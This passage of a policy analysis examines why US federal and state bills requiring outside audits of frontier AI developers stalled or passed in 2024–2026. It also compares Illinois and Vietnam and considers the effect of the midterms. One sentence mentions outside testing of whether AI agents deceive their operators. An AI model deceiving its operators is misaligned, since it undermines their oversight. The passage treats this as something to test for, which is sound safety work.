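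Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports Cruz's reasons. He thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and warned against legislating hastily.

Cruz's objection does not show how the Senate would have voted. The bill was so new that it had no number, and senators normally reserve unanimous consent for measures that nobody opposes, so Warner must have expected an objection. His request did force a leading opponent to explain himself in public.

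### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI up to December

The FRONTIER Act began in June 2026 as part of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the draft required outside audits twice a year and overrode state laws on AI development for three years. Civil society groups, safety advocates and labour groups criticised it for overriding the states.

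Over seven weeks of revisions, the sponsors narrowed that part, as Capitol Releases records, but kept the outside assessment and made it more elaborate, with yearly audits for large developers and licensed verifiers for the largest. They also narrowed the definition of catastrophe in the July text by requiring the harm to come from a single incident. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft, unlike the state laws, did not have this requirement.

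The U.S. House of Representatives referred the bill, which had three sponsors from each party, to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. It did not reach the floor, and neither did any of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In October the committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, endorsed part of FRONTIER. But *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that many Democrats considered it a nonstarter because it still overrode state laws, and that party leaders resented Trahan for proposing it without going through them.

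Trahan removed the override in November and said that talks with Obernolte were continuing. By early December, MONITOR was only days old and SAFE AI was still a discussion draft. SAFE AI was the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party, and its Republican support consisted of one person. (Warner has a separate bill with the same short name, which concerns sexual abuse imagery.)

### Missing standards and the cost to small firms

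The lack of agreed standards is one explanation specific to assessment, whereas some others would apply to almost any failed AI bill. Opponents argue that without a standard, an auditor can only offer an opinion, which the company has to pay for. If this concern decided the outcome, legislators should drop audits but keep disclosure, since a company can publish a safety plan without anyone setting a pass mark. Legislators in New York and California did this, and doubts about whether assessors were ready also led the EU to narrow its plans.

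If missing standards were the main reason these bills failed, bills that left time to write them should have done better. S.3312 would have had the Commerce Department write the standards first, and it still died. SB 53 would have given auditors more than four years to prepare. A legislator worried only about missing standards could have accepted that delay, or had the auditor check whether the developer kept its own published promises, as FRONTIER's auditors would.

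The cost to small firms explains even less. If it were decisive, bills that exempted small firms should have passed. SB 1047 exempted nearly all developers, and Newsom complained that it paid too little attention to small models. The final versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit providing moderate assurance would cost $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of that revenue threshold.

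Opponents of SB 1047 had a better argument about indirect costs. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that developers would stop releasing models openly if the law held them responsible for what others did with them, and that start-ups and universities would suffer. Her warning is a serious objection to the bill's liability and shutdown rules, but an audit requirement alone would not have the same effect. Cost is a somewhat better explanation for the failure of Canada's AIDA, because that bill would have covered many ordinary businesses.

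### Company lobbying

If company lobbying decides which bills become law, the leading developers' positions on a bill should predict its outcome. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which was vetoed, although Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which became law, a few days after legislators removed its audit requirement. The timing suggests a bargain but does not prove one, since legislators may have cut the audits for other reasons.

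Events in 2026 fit this explanation less well, because developers evidently could not get a bill passed just by asking for one. According to the headline of PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), Trump and Congress were not rushing to act. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks, but the talks still stalled.

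AI companies may still influence what a bill contains. Anthropic's leaked draft called for independent evaluation but let evaluators certify their own fitness. Hashim argues that passing it could forestall stronger regulation later. A company can sincerely want a law and also want a weak assessor, so its public support for regulation is weak evidence of its position on the assessment clause. If this version of the theory is right, laws that companies help to write should still require assessment, but in a weaker form. Nobody can test that at the federal level until Congress passes a law.

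### Losing to China

The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, argued in September that AI companies could police themselves. He rejected a moratorium because "then we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). This worry is reasonable, since Chinese developers may catch up if only American developers must wait months for approval.

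This worry should produce strong opposition to rules that delay a release but little to other rules. MONITOR, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Warner's 45-day period would all delay releases. But FRONTIER's sponsors would let a developer release a model without its verifier's approval, and an annual audit under SB 53 would not have delayed any release. Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, which none of these bills would impose. Chinese companies also face checks, since those that offer public AI services must file test results and wait for the authorities to accept them.

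The argument clearly matters to Republican leaders in Washington. But it cannot explain the deletions from the New York and California bills, since the same legislators passed the rest of each bill, and it has little to do with how AIDA ended.

### Overriding state laws

Many Republicans will accept federal rules only if they replace state ones. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that experience with other technologies has shown a regulatory patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". If three states each required a separate $1 million audit, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.6 per cent of it on audits. The developer could afford that, but might also face three definitions of a serious incident and three auditors who disagree.

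Supporters of state laws answer that Congress might replace a working rule with a weaker one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Senator Maria Cantwell opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak, and the letter ARI published calls for a federal minimum that states can add to.

A federal bill should therefore lose Democrats if it overrides state laws and Republicans if it does not. FRONTIER comes close to a direct test of this. Many Democrats rejected the version with the override, and the bill's Republican co-author did not formally sign on to the version without it. The dispute over state laws is the best explanation of what happened to federal bills in 2026, but it would apply equally to a bill that required only disclosure, and it cannot explain why two states cut audits from their own laws.

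Some groups are more flexible than their slogans suggest. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, for example, signed the September letter and also backed the version of FRONTIER that overrode some state laws.

### Disagreement over who should test

Many politicians want some outside assessment, but they disagree about who should do it. Fathom wants licensed private verifiers, the SAFE AI sponsors want government evaluators, and Hawley wants the Energy Department. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, suggested that industry write its own rules with "some sort of a certification", perhaps like international standards for quality management. That would resemble an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Cantwell would divide the work. An aide told Roll Call that testing for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while an outside group might be better at testing whether agents deceive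 their operators.

Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate. Suppose 65 senators want outside assessment, but 25 want government testers, 25 want licensed verifiers and 15 want industry-led certification. If each group votes only for its own design, no bill gets more than 25 votes. If the first two groups compromise, their bill gets 50 votes, which is still ten short. To pass a bill, all three groups have to accept a design that at least two of them did not want.

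If these bills fail because legislators disagree about who should do the assessment, there should be many bills with few sponsors each, and there are. Assessment requirements should also pass more easily where legislators agree on the assessor, but California's legislators had settled on private auditors and still removed them. Legislators may also be less divided than they look, because sponsors stress their differences when they introduce rival bills. Only a vote would show how many would accept their second choice.

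### Rules that let one person stop a bill

Several officeholders can each stop a bill alone. A senator can block unanimous consent, a Speaker can keep a bill off the House floor, a governor can veto it, and a Canadian prime minister can end the session. If these powers were the main obstacle, we would expect bills to gain wide support before one person stopped them.

This explanation fits SB 1047 well, since both chambers had passed the bill with large majorities. It fits AIDA in part, though the committee had already spent more than a year on the bill and might have continued for a long time. It fits Warner's bill only superficially, because Cruz's objection blocked only a faster procedure, and the bill could still have gone through the ordinary one. It does not fit the audit clauses in New York and California at all, because legislators who could have kept them took them out, without any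 veto.

The low base rate of passage, the 60-vote rule and the dispute over state laws would be enough to stop most federal AI bills, with or without an assessment clause. Missing standards and company pressure remain the most plausible explanations for the two deletions from state bills. They may have worked together, since a company that dislikes audits can truthfully object that no standard exists.

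### Illinois and Vietnam

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect.

Illinois enacted its audit requirement with no better technical standard to rely on than California had a year earlier, which shows that legislators can require audits before the standards are finished. The September warnings from AI company staff cannot explain why the Illinois bill succeeded, because they came two months after it was signed.

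Two differences from California seem relevant. First, California and New York had already required large developers to publish safety frameworks, so Illinois added fewer new requirements. Second, Illinois has far less to lose if leading AI companies complain or leave. Newsom noted in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. New York is a partial counterexample to the second point, because its legislators cut the audits even though the largest developers are not based there.

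Vietnam's National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use and again after a significant change. A registered or recognised assessment body must assess the high-risk systems on a list that the prime minister issues. Providers of other high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves or hire such a body.

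This is close to the EU's compromise, in which most high-risk systems also do not need outside assessment. Vietnam's mandate will cover very few systems if the prime minister's list is short. Systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health care, education and finance, so there is little experience with the law.

Vietnam is a one-party state whose assembly rarely rejects a government bill, which fits the explanation based on blocking powers. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in Illinois, but also in California and New York, so one-party control may help an audit clause survive without guaranteeing it. Legislators in both successful cases put off the hardest part. Illinois delayed the audits, and Vietnam's assembly left the prime minister to decide which systems need an outside assessor.

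### Does disclosure survive more often than auditing?

Five measures on frontier AI contained both a duty to disclose and a duty to undergo outside assessment at some stage:

| Measure | Disclosure | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Vetoed |
| RAISE Act | Became law | Removed |
| SB 53 | Became law | Removed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Became law | Became law, from 2028 |
| FRONTIER, June draft to July bill | Kept | Kept, but no vote |

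All three enacted laws kept a disclosure duty, but only one kept an auditing duty. The RAISE Act and SB 53 kept disclosure alone. If each duty had been equally likely to be the one kept, disclosure would still have survived in both laws one time in four, so the count alone is weak evidence that disclosure is more likely to survive.

There are also good reasons to expect the pattern. A company words its own disclosure, while an auditor can write something the company would not want to see in court. Employers in New York City who paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them may have had the same worry. However, part of the pattern arises because audits usually depend on disclosure. A disclosure duty works without an auditor, but an auditor usually needs a published framework or report to check, so a legislator who removes the disclosure duty leaves the auditor with little to do.

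Bargaining does not always weaken a bill's assessment requirements, as FRONTIER's seven weeks of revision and SB 1047 both show. When Wiener rewrote SB 1047 in August 2024 to satisfy critics, he gave up a proposed state agency but kept the audits.

### What the midterms change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They will choose which bills get hearings and votes, so neither Johnson nor Cruz can then keep a bill off the agenda. Hashim and Irwin expected Cantwell to chair the Commerce Committee after a Democratic win, and her principles include independent audits to confirm compliance with federal standards. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in Transformer, strong AI legislation is much more likely after the election.

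But the Senate's 60-vote rule remains, and Hashim and Irwin pointed out that Democrats would need Republican votes even if they controlled Congress. Those votes will be harder to get for a bill that leaves state laws alone. Supporters of outside assessment still disagree about who should do it. Any bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so Schiff, who introduced MONITOR in December, had one month to get it passed before he would need to reintroduce it.

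President Trump can also veto any bill that passes, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. In mid-September he called the warnings about AI a "hoax". Two weeks later he and the heads of the leading companies signed a joint commitment to steps that include external auditors. According to Roll Call, the commitment includes the statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". A bill that legally required those auditors would be easier for him to sign than one that let officials refuse a release, and the companies would find it hard to object to a check they had already promised.
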